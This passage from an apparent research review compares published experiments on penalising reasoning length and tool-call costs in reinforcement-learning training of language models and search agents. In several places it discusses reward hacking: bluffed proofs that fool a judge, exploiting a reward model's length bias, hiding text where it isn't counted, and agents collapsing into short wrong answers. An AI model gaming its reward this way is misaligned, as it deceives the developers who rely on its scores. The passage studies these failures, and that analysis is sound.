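and a wrong one earns nothing beyond the formatting point. The budget B_t follows the model's own behaviour, at 85% of the moving average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α_t starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at each update while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by at least two percentage points over the last 100 steps. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

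The table gives accuracy and mean tokens on four benchmarks. Results for the run rewarded only for correctness and format are from step 1,000, and results for the other trained runs are from step 1,200.

| Benchmark | Before training | No length term | Fixed gate, run 1 | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 4,091 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
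| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 56.2% / 7,982 | 33.2% / 4,767 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

On MATH-500, ACOER cut tokens by 62% and lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The run without a length term also used 26% fewer tokens, so that term does not explain the whole reduction. The formatting point may have contributed to the 26%. An attempt cut off at the token limit has no final answer to format, so it probably lost this point as well as the one for correctness. If so, even the gated runs rewarded finishing sooner on problems the model could not solve.

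The loss on MATH-500 came from the hardest of its five levels, where ACOER solved five fewer of the 134 problems than the original model, lowering accuracy from 78.4% to 74.6%. ACOER solved one more problem at each of the three middle levels. The drop at the hardest level may be due to chance, because ACOER did slightly better than the original model on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 hard problems from the same collection.

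The fixed-gate run that did not collapse looks much worse on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500. Its OlympiadBench score of 33.2% is close to the 30–33% of the three published methods that collapsed. ACOER kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench with only slightly more tokens, which is the best sign that the added controls help.

The comparison is tentative because it rests on one ACOER run. The fixed gate survived on MATH-500 in one of its two runs, so one surviving ACOER run would be unsurprising even if the controls had no effect. None of the published tables separates the effect of the moving budget from that of the adjustable weight.

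The controls are also weaker than they appear. If the weight updates at every step, it can grow from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 163 steps, well above the fixed gate's 0.3. A steady loss of 1.9 percentage points per 100 steps would never trigger a reduction. Reducing the weight also has almost no effect in all-correct cohorts, where GRPO cancels it.

With the linear bonus that Lee and colleagues use in their other runs, each token saved under a fixed limit is worth the same at every answer length, while a shrinking budget makes each token worth more. This doesn't quite match their explanation of the moving budget, which says that a fixed limit gives progressively larger bonuses for small savings as answers shorten.

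The curve g may offer more protection than the budget, because using half the budget already earns 70% of the largest possible bonus, which leaves little reason to make answers much shorter. But the printed formula is undefined for correct answers more than 2% longer than the moving average, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The code must handle those answers by some other rule, which affects how strong the pressure to be brief is.

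### A case where the ungated model stayed long

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison that had a different outcome. They trained DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, another small reasoning model, to stop reasoning once it had enough information. Each cohort contained three complete attempts and nine shortened ones, made by cutting each complete attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and prompting the model to answer immediately.

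A correct, well-formatted answer earned 1 plus a length reward that ran from 0.05 for the longest correct attempt to 1.19 for the shortest. In the ungated version, wrong answers also earned the length reward. If the scale was the same, a model could earn more from the shortest wrong answer (1.29) than from the longest correct one (1.05).

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last two rows keep the gate but change the weights.

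| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Length reward on correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward on all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Gated, length weight 1.5, correctness weight 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| Gated, length weight 1.0, correctness weight 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |

The gated run scored 3.1 percentage points higher than the ungated one and used 42% fewer tokens. The ungated model barely shortened its answers, so it did not collapse into short wrong ones. Han and colleagues suggest that short wrong answers and long correct answers earned similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct ones. That could explain a small reduction in length, but not why the model wrote more than it did with no length reward.

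The last two rows make the gate's effect harder to isolate. The main gated run used a length weight of 1.0 and a correctness weight of 0.9. Raising either weight with the gate in place lengthened the answers by about 1,800 tokens, nearly as much as removing the gate did. The increase is especially odd for the length weight, which rewards brevity. Each setting was run only once, so these differences could reflect unstable training as much as the gate.

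Han and colleagues call the longer answers in the last two rows reward hacking, because the model wrote more to secure the correctness reward. Working longer to get more answers right defeats the aim of saving tokens, but it is not hacking in the sense used here.

The training also lasted only 100 steps. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GRPO+LP still scored 86.8% at step 400 and collapsed later. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but this run might also have collapsed if it had continued.

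### Gates on rewards for good reasoning

A correctness gate can restrict any secondary reward, including one for the quality of the reasoning. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested such a gate on multi-part exam problems whose last part usually asks for a proof. A language model judged whether each answer was correct and scored its reasoning from 1 to 5. With a hard gate, a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and a wrong answer earned 0. A soft gate gave wrong answers some reward for their reasoning, and a third version simply added the correctness and reasoning rewards.

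| Gate | Accuracy | Test problems solved | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 of 46 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 of 46 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 of 46 | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues call the last column the reward-hacking rate, but it measures reward hacking only indirectly. The judge's instructions capped the reasoning score of a wrong answer at 3, so the column counts wrong answers that reached the cap. Some may be bluffs, such as proofs that copy the stated conclusion and pad it with invalid steps, while others may be honest attempts that failed near the end.

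The accuracy differences amount to two or three problems. Three runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, so the other two versions fall just below that range. But Tu and colleagues tried eight other settings of the two constants in the hard-gated reward, and those scored between 39.4% and 42.8%. The hard gate's lead is therefore no larger than the effect of choosing good constants, and the comparison uses the best of the nine settings.

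Removing the gate changed training only when both attempts in a cohort failed. Each cohort contained two attempts, so GRPO used only their order. Even without the gate, a correct answer earned at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3 because of the cap, so the correct answer still ranked first. When both attempts failed, the ungated version trained the model to imitate the one with the better reasoning score. Any harm must have come from these all-wrong cohorts. With an ungated length term, they would teach the model to imitate the shorter failure.

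In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) gated a reward for good strategies on correctness. Their method, SURE, has a model write a short strategy before its solution. A separate network, which has learned from repeated trials which strategies tend to lead to correct answers, scores the strategy without seeing the solution. Correctness has a weight of 0.7, the strategy score 0.2 and format 0.1. The method standardises the strategy scores within each group of eight and sets the score to zero for wrong answers.

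| Reward, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 58.37% |
| Full SURE | 60.24% |
| SURE without the gate | 59.25% |
| SURE without standardised scores | 59.26% |

Removing either the correctness gate or the standardisation of scores lost about half of the gain from the strategy reward. Without the gate, accuracy peaked in the second of three passes through the training data and then declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to strategies that the scoring network rated highly but that did not produce correct answers. The run without standardised scores kept pace until the third pass, and they attribute its later loss to a gradual drift in the scale of the scores.

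The timing fits both explanations, but ordinary overtraining could produce the same pattern. A strategy score that rose while accuracy fell would be more direct evidence of hacking. Zhang and colleagues also trained each version only once. They sampled ten answers per test problem, which reduces test noise but does not measure how much a second training run would differ.

The claim that the gate matters most on the hardest problems is also uncertain. Removing the gate lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 by 2 percentage points, equal to six of 300 sampled answers. On AIME 2025, where the model scored lower and the problems were presumably harder for it, the drop was only 0.67 points.

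As in Tu and colleagues' experiment, the ungated reward seldom ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.2 for strategy, the wrong answer's strategy score would have to be at least 3.5 standard deviations higher than the correct answer's, and the largest possible gap in a cohort of eight is 4. The ungated strategy score could still shift the advantages in mixed cohorts, and when all eight attempts had the same verdict and format, the ranking depended on it alone.

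### How far these results apply to costs

When every attempt in a cohort fails, an ungated token count determines the training signal, just as an ungated reasoning score does, so this part of the evidence also applies to cost terms.

Removing the correctness gate probably does more harm to a cost term than to a reasoning score. Reasoning scores usually rise with correctness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, strategies in the top fifth by score led to correct answers 80.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% in the bottom fifth. The higher-scoring of two failures may therefore contain something worth learning. There is no similar reason to expect useful reasoning in the shorter of two failures, which on hard problems may just be the one the model abandoned sooner.

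The kind of hacking also differs. A model can fool a judge with reasoning that only looks good, and the gate limits the reward for doing so. Token counts are harder to game, except by moving text to where it isn't counted. If the count is reliable, the main risk is that the model saves tokens by skipping necessary work.

In both reasoning experiments, correct answers nearly always outranked wrong ones even without the gate, but accuracy was lower when the researchers removed it. If that pattern is real, developers can't adequately replace the gate with a cost weight small enough to keep every correct answer above every wrong one.

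## Controlled experiments that change how costs are compared

A developer who keeps the correctness gate still has to choose a standard for judging length. Four research groups have tested this choice on the same small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, comparing cohort-relative rewards with one another and with fixed token limits. One relative reward severely reduced the model's accuracy on easy problems in one study but did little harm in two others. The most likely reason is that the studies converted rewards into advantages differently.

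### A gated reward that failed on easy problems

Li and colleagues compared GR3, their multiplicative reward, with Arora and Zanette's rule, which penalizes correct attempts according to how many standard deviations their length is from the cohort's mean. They also tested two fixed length limits, with no reward for attempts over the limit. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens after 800 training steps, measured on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and on the easier MATH-500. Before training, the model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500.

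| Length rule | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 41.0% / 12,885 | 87.2% / 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% / 3,419 | 86.5% / 1,438 |
| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% / 6,684 | 87.6% / 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.01 | 41.4% / 9,544 | 76.0% / 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 41.3% / 10,412 | 60.5% / 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% / 8,760 | 88.7% / 2,405 |

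Arora and Zanette's rule has a correctness gate, yet at λ = 0.2 the model lost more than a quarter of its MATH-500 accuracy while keeping all of its gains on AIME. Short answers alone can't explain the loss, because the model trained with a 4,000-token limit used about as many tokens on MATH-500 and scored 86.5%. The relative rule must have removed more of the tokens the model needed to answer correctly.

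By the definition used here, this was a training failure, not reward hacking. At λ = 0.01, a correct answer receives a reward of at least 0.99, so no reduction in length could offset an 11-point loss of accuracy. The rule also compares attempts within their own cohort, which keeps the average penalty on correct attempts near λ/2 however short they become. Shortening every answer therefore does not raise the average reward, but the shorter attempts in each cohort still get larger advantages.

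Li and colleagues call the problem difficulty over-adaptation. They say it occurs because a rule based on spread penalises extra tokens most on easy prompts. The results fit this explanation, since the rule at λ = 0.2 cut tokens relative to plain GRPO by 78% on MATH-500 but by only 19% on AIME.

The explanation is probably incomplete, because when every answer in a group is correct, GRPO cancels λ and the choice of length formula hardly matters. That would explain why a twentyfold change in λ hardly affected the length of MATH-500 answers. GR3 discards those groups, and Li and colleagues describe this filter only as part of their own method. Training with Arora and Zanette's rule and the same filter would show how much of GR3's lead comes from its formula.

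The Kimi k1.5 reward has no row in the table because of the training collapse mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the reward's incomplete gate, but the failure of Arora and Zanette's rule suggests that a full gate might not have prevented it.

### Why the same rule did less harm elsewhere

Peng and colleagues compared their method, DDCA, with a baseline called TLMRE. This is almost certainly Arora and Zanette's rule, which failed in the GR3 study. Peng and colleagues cite Su and Cardie for it, but the acronym matches the title of Arora and Zanette's paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. The description of a "non-linear length penalty" also fits Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, and the DDCA paper's abstract names their work as a baseline.

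The next table gives Peng and colleagues' results for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the original ("Distill") and DeepScaleR, which had already been trained further with reinforcement learning. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. The averages also cover MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a competition set.

| Training | Distill, GSM8K | Distill, AIME 2025 | Distill, average | DeepScaleR, GSM8K | DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR, average |
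|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 21.9% / 12,158 | 65.0% / 6,612 | 86.9% / 1,700 | 31.1% / 8,301 | 72.5% / 4,522 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% / 1,921 | 25.0% / 11,202 | 68.1% / 6,061 | 87.2% / 1,424 | 30.8% / 7,994 | 72.5% / 4,182 |
| Linear penalty, GRPO | 76.1% / 421 | 23.3% / 10,160 | 64.6% / 4,747 | 77.2% / 224 | 27.5% / 6,437 | 68.3% / 2,981 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 | 83.2% / 1,138 | 25.2% / 8,879 | 66.7% / 4,590 | 87.1% / 1,433 | 30.8% / 7,044 | 72.1% / 3,824 |
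| TLMRE | 84.3% / 1,826 | 25.0% / 11,465 | 66.8% / 6,205 | 86.4% / 785 | 29.2% / 6,879 | 71.0% / 3,431 |
| DDCA | 85.0% / 1,211 | 26.5% / 9,616 | 68.5% / 4,908 | 86.9% / 672 | 29.8% / 6,109 | 72.2% / 3,095 |

TLMRE did not seriously damage either model. On MATH-500 it left Distill's accuracy at 85.5% and lowered DeepScaleR's only from 90.1% to 89.3%. The Distill result is weak evidence that the rule is safe, because the model wrote slightly more than it did when trained on correctness alone. The DeepScaleR result is stronger evidence, because the rule halved that model's tokens on GSM8K while lowering accuracy by half a point.

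The difference may lie in the training method. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes Arora and Zanette's original recipe, which computes advantages by leave-one-out (RLOO). Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the others, with no division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues instead used the standard GRPO advantage.

That change is large when all attempts are correct. For four attempts with evenly spaced lengths and λ = 0.01, the shortest gets an advantage of about 0.004 under leave-one-out and 1.32 under GRPO. Raising λ to 0.2 increases the leave-one-out advantage to 0.08 but leaves the GRPO advantage at 1.32. A small λ therefore protects accuracy in the original leave-one-out recipe but not in the GRPO version.

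The linear penalty in Peng and colleagues' table reproduced the GR3 study's pattern. It subtracts a fixed amount per token and does not divide by the spread of lengths, but they trained it with GRPO. On GSM8K, tokens fell by 75% for Distill and 87% for DeepScaleR, and accuracy fell by 5 and 10 points. On AIME 2025, tokens fell by only 16% and 22%. Peng and colleagues argue that a static penalty is too lenient on easy problems, but their own results show the largest cuts there.

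A third group, Li and colleagues, tested Arora and Zanette's rule with leave-one-out advantages in their DRPO study and also saw no collapse. They scored each model by the share of tokens it saved minus ten times its relative loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model trained with the rule at λ = 0.2 scored +0.325. Because token savings can't exceed 100%, the model must have lost less than 7% of its accuracy. A loss as large as the one in the GR3 study would have given a score below −2.

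The studies also differ in ways that could hide a collapse. The DRPO group evaluated every 200 steps and reported the most accurate checkpoint, so its results would not show any later deterioration. The GR3 table reports every method at step 800. No study tested the rule with both kinds of advantage while keeping everything else fixed, so the division by the standard deviation is the best explanation but has not been established.

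### Adjusting the charge to the pass rate

DDCA compares correct attempts only with each other and weakens the length term when the pass rate is low. It used 19% fewer tokens on Distill and 26% fewer on DeepScaleR than training on correctness alone, with average accuracy within half a point on both. Peng and colleagues' headline saving of about 60% on GSM8K applies only to DeepScaleR, and the saving on Distill was 28%. Both GSM8K figures are measured against the untrained model.

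They also removed each part of the method in turn, using Distill.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 86.2% / 3,248 | 26.5% / 9,616 |
| Without pass-rate scaling | 86.3% / 3,044 | 21.9% / 8,992 |
| Length compared across the whole cohort | 86.5% / 3,973 | 25.4% / 11,111 |

Without pass-rate scaling, the model lost all of its improvement on AIME but nothing on MATH-500. Scaling should prevent this kind of loss, because hard prompts have low pass rates. The size of the effect is uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the full method scored lower on it in a separate test of the length weight β, with 23.1% to 24.9% compared with 26.5% here. Using the best of those runs would reduce the benefit of scaling from 4.6 points to 3.0.

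The last row is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues say that failures in the baseline weaken the pressure to be brief, and the model wrote more when they included failures. But a change in the effective weight could produce the same result. The leave-one-out formula multiplies the gap between two correct attempts by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts it compares. With two correct attempts out of eight, comparing only the correct ones doubles the gap, while comparing all eight raises it by a seventh. The full method therefore rewards brevity more strongly at the same β. A fair test would adjust β until both versions produced answers of equal length.

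Peng and colleagues also report that DDCA beat TLMRE by 1.2 points on the hardest level of MATH-500 and by 0.2 points on the two easiest levels. They take this as confirmation of their account. The hardest level has 134 problems with four answers each, so 1.2 points is about six answers out of 536.

### Keeping the signal positive for correct attempts

DRPO never gives a correct attempt a negative signal. The DRPO group trained three models for up to 1,000 steps and compared the method with three others that use ordinary advantages. The table shows each method's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and its mean token count, at the setting where its combined score was best.

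| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 56.7% / 2,531 | 69.2% / 2,649 | 61.9% / 2,249 |
| ALP | 60.6% / 3,494 | 67.9% / 2,170 | 63.7% / 2,358 |
| HAPO | 53.4% / 1,791 | 59.6% / 1,717 | 59.5% / 1,981 |
| DRPO | 62.4% / 1,527 | 71.4% / 1,502 | 69.0% / 1,758 |

DRPO had the highest accuracy and the shortest answers on every model. Part of its lead came from building on DisCO, a training method that was already stronger without a length term. On the 7B model, the reported scores imply a starting accuracy of about 73.3% for DisCO and 70.2% for leave-one-out training. DRPO lost 2.6% of its starting accuracy while cutting tokens by 51%, whereas Arora and Zanette's rule lost 7.1% while cutting them by 38%, so DRPO still has an advantage after accounting for its stronger baseline.

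That advantage depends on the problem. The group's combined scores for the 1.5B model also compare each method with its own version without a length term. On GSM8K, DRPO scored 0.66, against 0.25 for Arora and Zanette's rule. The two tied at 0.33 on MATH-500 and did about equally badly on AIME (−0.73 for DRPO and −0.69 for the rule). DRPO's AIME score means it lost between 7% and 17% of its accuracy there. It did better on logic puzzles, where it cut tokens by a third and accuracy stayed at about 97%.

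HAPO was the least accurate method on all three models. This fits the earlier calculation that its standard, the shortest correct answer so far, can give most correct attempts a negative advantage. But HAPO also penalises long wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the standard.

ALP illustrates how GRPO magnifies small weights. Its best setting on the 7B model penalized each token by at most one billionth, so even an 8,000-token answer lost less than 0.00001 in reward. Answers still ended at 2,170 tokens, while leave-one-out and DisCO training without a length term ended near 3,000.

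Raising ALP's weight tenfold and then a hundredfold lowered its combined score from −0.13 to −0.68 and −1.57. All-wrong cohorts could explain this decline. Suppose lengths vary by 1,000 tokens and GRPO adds 0.000001 to the denominator. The three weights then produce 50%, 91% and 99% of the full pressure to be brief in all-correct cohorts. In all-wrong cohorts, where ALP's pass-rate factor is at its minimum of one-eighth, they produce 11%, 56% and 93%. The two larger weights would therefore mainly add pressure to fail quickly.

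### Relative rewards against fixed limits

The fixed token limits in the GR3 study did not hurt performance on MATH-500, but they prevented most of the improvement that training could produce on AIME. The model trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 32.5% on AIME, barely above its 30.0% before training, while GR3 reached 44.0%. Li and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer during testing, so the lower score came from what the model learned in training, not from answers being cut off.

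Peng and colleagues tested the same kind of limit, and it performed closer to the relative methods. On DeepScaleR, the 4,000-token limit matched DDCA's accuracy, though DDCA used 19% fewer tokens. A fixed limit never did the damage on GSM8K that the linear penalty did. Once all answers to an easy problem are correct and within the limit, they earn the same reward, and training no longer favors shorter ones.

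GR3's larger comparisons are less controlled because they include models that other groups had already trained. DLER, a 1.5B model trained with a fixed length limit, scored 82.1% on AMC 2023 with 2,419 tokens, while GR3 scored 81.6% with 4,153. On AIME 2024, GR3 scored 45.2% to DLER's 34.3% but used more than twice as many tokens. The better choice depends on how much a developer values solving hard problems over saving tokens.

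A length limit can also depend on the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues usually trained with a fixed target length, but in one experiment on Qwen3-0.6B they set the target at the 90th percentile of the lengths of correct answers. The longest tenth of correct answers then always counted as failures, however short the answers had become, so training continued to favour shorter answers after a fixed limit would have stopped doing so. The model did better when tests allowed only 4,000 tokens, but no better or slightly worse at 32,000, and training became less stable.

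Relative rewards can prevent chat training from exploiting a learned reward model's bias toward long replies, a use that a limit on reasoning doesn't cover. When Li and colleagues trained with such a reward model, plain GRPO exploited the bias, and the length term in GR3 prevented this. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares chat replies, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average reply from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, GRPO lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR3 raised it to 44.1.

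GR3 also kept coding accuracy within a point of GRPO on a 7B model while using 32% fewer tokens on one benchmark and 56% fewer on another. Its strength, α, still had to be tuned. At α = 1.0, answers became much shorter but accuracy improved less, while values below 0.33 lengthened answers without a consistent gain in accuracy.

### Hard prompts and missing failures

Wu and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. This conflicts with their explanation of the length collapse on hard prompts, described earlier, which they attribute to a length penalty on wrong answers.

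A looser version of their account works better. Every rewarded attempt is short and failures tend to be longer, so brevity predicts reward even though the formula doesn't penalize failures for length. On hard prompts, rewarded attempts are rare, so GRPO gives each one a large advantage. A few short successes, some of them perhaps lucky guesses, can dominate training.

Which prompts are risky therefore depends on the reward. A reward that keeps ranking correct answers by length does the most damage on easy prompts, where all attempts succeed and GRPO magnifies small differences. Wu and colleagues' threshold gives no signal on those prompts and fails where successes are scarce. Their model trained only on easier prompts did about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on all the prompts, and what it learned about length in mathematics transferred to coding.

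They also tested leaving some attempts out of the update. This sounds like a correctness gate, but it has a very different effect.

| Attempts left out | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Stable training |
| All wrong attempts | Length collapse; the model stopped reasoning |
| Long correct and short wrong attempts | Similar collapse |
| Every attempt over 4,000 tokens | Very long outputs, almost all wrong |
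| Long correct attempts only | Somewhat longer answers, higher accuracy |

Suppose a cohort has three short correct attempts, one long correct attempt and four wrong ones. With all eight in the update, the short correct attempts each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training discourages wrong answers as well as long ones. If the wrong attempts are left out, the long correct attempt is the only negative example, so the model learns to prefer short attempts and nothing discourages a short guess. A correctness gate avoids this because it exempts wrong attempts from the length penalty but keeps them in the update, where they score 0 and get a negative advantage.

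The third kind of omission, which counts only attempts under 4,000 tokens, fails in the opposite direction. Overlong answers can no longer receive a negative advantage, so the model can write them without penalty. Wu and colleagues saw this failure begin after about 200 steps.

The best trade-off in these experiments came from stopping every attempt at the 4,000-token target during training. An answer that would have exceeded the target is left unfinished, so no correct answer receives zero reward for being too long, and the cohort no longer contains pairs of correct answers that differ only in length and reward. Sampling 24 attempts per prompt instead of 8 also helped accuracy recover faster on mathematics but made little difference on code.

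### Losses that one token budget hides

Wu and colleagues tested their models with budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that the ranking of rewards depended on the budget. The Kimi k1.5 reward did best at 2,000 tokens, where a model gains simply by finishing in time. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of models trained with it stagnated or collapsed. A developer who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have chosen the reward that most damaged the model's ability on long problems.

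This is a second sign of a problem with the Kimi k1.5 reward, after the collapse in the GR3 study. Another reward, Laser, which adds a bonus to correct answers under a length limit, recovered from an early loss at a 32,000-token test budget as training continued. Results can therefore mislead as much because of when in training a model is tested as because of the token budget. Wu and colleagues describe a first phase in which training answers shrink from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and a second in which length stays steady while accuracy improves.

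The DRPO comparison used a cap of 8,000 tokens for both training and testing. In the GR3 study, the untrained 1.5B model averaged 16,531 tokens on AIME 2024, so that cap would cut off many of its answers. The DRPO results therefore don't measure how much any of the methods reduced ability on such problems.

Averages over repeated attempts can also hide a loss. Wu and colleagues applied their final recipe to six Qwen3 models and sampled eight answers to each AIME 2025 problem.

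| Model | Mean accuracy, before → after | Solved at least once in eight, before → after | Mean tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
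| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

Mean accuracy held up everywhere, but the three models that started with the highest accuracy solved fewer distinct problems. They may have become more reliable on problems they could already solve while losing some they had solved only rarely. Each model lost only one or two problems out of 30, so chance could explain the losses. The table also lacks runs trained on correctness alone, which would separate the effect of the length rule from that of further training.

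### A centred penalty with hidden reasoning

Ning and colleagues tested their centred penalty on a model based on Llama 3.2 1B, which reasons in internal numerical states instead of words and decides after each step whether to stop. They found that the penalty alone could still reduce accuracy, but they give no figures for this.

Their published runs also include a safeguard they added, a reward for longer reasoning. One version of the model went from 49.7% to 50.1% on GSM8K while its reasoning fell from 8 tokens to 3.8. Two tokens in each count are compulsory markers, so the actual reasoning fell by about 70%. The other version went from 51.4% with 10.3 tokens to 48.1% with 3.9, a loss of about 43 of the 1,319 test problems. Even with the safeguard, the same reward preserved accuracy in only one of the two versions.

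### Effects on written reasoning

In the published samples, shorter reasoning is sometimes easier to follow and sometimes leaves out steps a reader needs to check it. In Wu and colleagues' example, the trained model dropped fillers such as "Hmm", stopped restating the problem and wrote its calculations in compact mathematical form. A model they trained only on hard prompts also stopped double-checking its work. The DRPO group's samples kept some self-correction but had less repetitive back-and-forth.

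The GR3 study includes a worse case from the model trained with Arora and Zanette's rule. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote a single line that combined a cosine and a sine incorrectly, and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. A reader can see that the line is wrong but can't tell from it why the model chose that calculation.

These are selected examples, so they can't show how often length pressure makes reasoning harder to check. Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for excessive shortening in safety-critical uses where people need the full reasoning to verify an answer. A model can give the right answer with reasoning that nobody can follow, so accuracy and token counts would not reveal this problem.

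## Experiments with agents that pay for searches, tool calls and time

The experiments so far penalized models for the text they wrote. Experiments with agents also penalize actions, such as searching the web or running a program, which return information the model may not have. A model may still get a calculation right when it writes out less of it, but an agent that skips a search goes without whatever the search would have found.

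The value of an action is also hard to see in a small sample. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time after one search and 95% of the time after a second search that checks the first. The second search changes the outcome in one attempt in twenty and seems unnecessary in the rest. It would make no difference in about two-thirds of cohorts of eight attempts, so a cost term would usually favour skipping it.

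Actions also differ in the resources they use. Reading a local file takes almost no time or money, a commercial search costs money, and a long test run can take minutes. A developer has to choose a unit for the cost term, and the agent can reduce that term by using more of a resource the unit doesn't measure.

### The cheapest correct attempt as the standard

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained web research agents with a reward that multiplies three factors:

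R = correct × tool factor × token factor

The first factor is a hard correctness gate. The second depends on the attempt's total tool calls, weighted by tool type. Xie and colleagues set every weight to 1, so a web search counts the same as running a few lines of Python, and they list this as a limitation. Their search tool also accepts several queries in one call, so an agent can lower its count by combining queries without searching any less.

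The method then finds C_min, the lowest tool cost among the correct attempts in the cohort, and measures how far each attempt exceeds it:

d = (C − C_min) / (C_min + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. An exponential mapping turns the excess d into a factor between 0 and 1:

tool factor = 2 / (1 + e^d)

The cheapest correct attempt keeps its full reward, and one that costs twice as much keeps 54%. The token factor applies the same formula to the number of tokens the model wrote, which discourages the agent from replacing searches with long speculation. GRPO then standardises the rewards as usual.

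Xie and colleagues first sampled several attempts at each question and fine-tuned each model on the correct attempt with the best combined efficiency. They then ran reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question. On Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing open research agent, the two stages cut tool calls by 17% to 58% across four benchmarks and raised accuracy on all four. On GAIA, calls fell from 20.6 to 10.6 per question and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. The GAIA test had only 103 questions, so the accuracy gain amounts to about three questions. Telling the original agent to minimise tokens and tool calls cut calls by at most 12% and lowered accuracy by one to four points.

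### What the ablations isolate

The ablations used a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy and mean tool calls per question. BrowseComp and XBench-DeepSearch test web research, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains difficult academic questions.

| Training | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.0% / 13.4 | 30.9% / 65.5 | 66.5% / 24.5 | 25.9% / 27.9 |
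| Full reward | 77.0% / 10.9 | 32.8% / 47.2 | 69.9% / 20.1 | 27.8% / 19.5 |
| Without the comparison to the cheapest attempt | 78.0% / 15.5 | 33.9% / 74.1 | 64.1% / 25.4 | 28.3% / 31.1 |
| Without the correctness gate | 44.0% / 1.4 | 0.7% / 0.2 | 13.6% / 0.07 | 12.4% / 1.2 |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped using tools and its accuracy collapsed. This is the clearest case in the agent literature of a model giving up correctness for efficiency, but it is a weaker test of gating than it appears. The reward is a product of three factors, and only the gate rewards correctness. If Xie and colleagues simply removed it, the remaining reward depended on efficiency alone, and almost any training method would produce an agent that used few resources but was useless. An additive reward, which still gives some credit for a correct answer, would have been a fairer comparison.

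Xie and colleagues describe the collapsed agent's answers as immediate and vacuous. The agent had stopped searching, but it still wrote about 4,200 tokens per question on GAIA and 7,400 on BrowseComp.

The third row of the table seems to describe training with no pressure to save calls, since the agent made more calls than before reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the full reward made 21% to 37% fewer calls than the one in that run. Its accuracy was lower by about a point or less on three benchmarks and higher by almost six points, or six questions, on GAIA. This is good evidence for including some kind of cost term, but it doesn't show that the most efficient correct attempt is a better standard than, for example, the average one.

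### When the cheapest attempt was lucky

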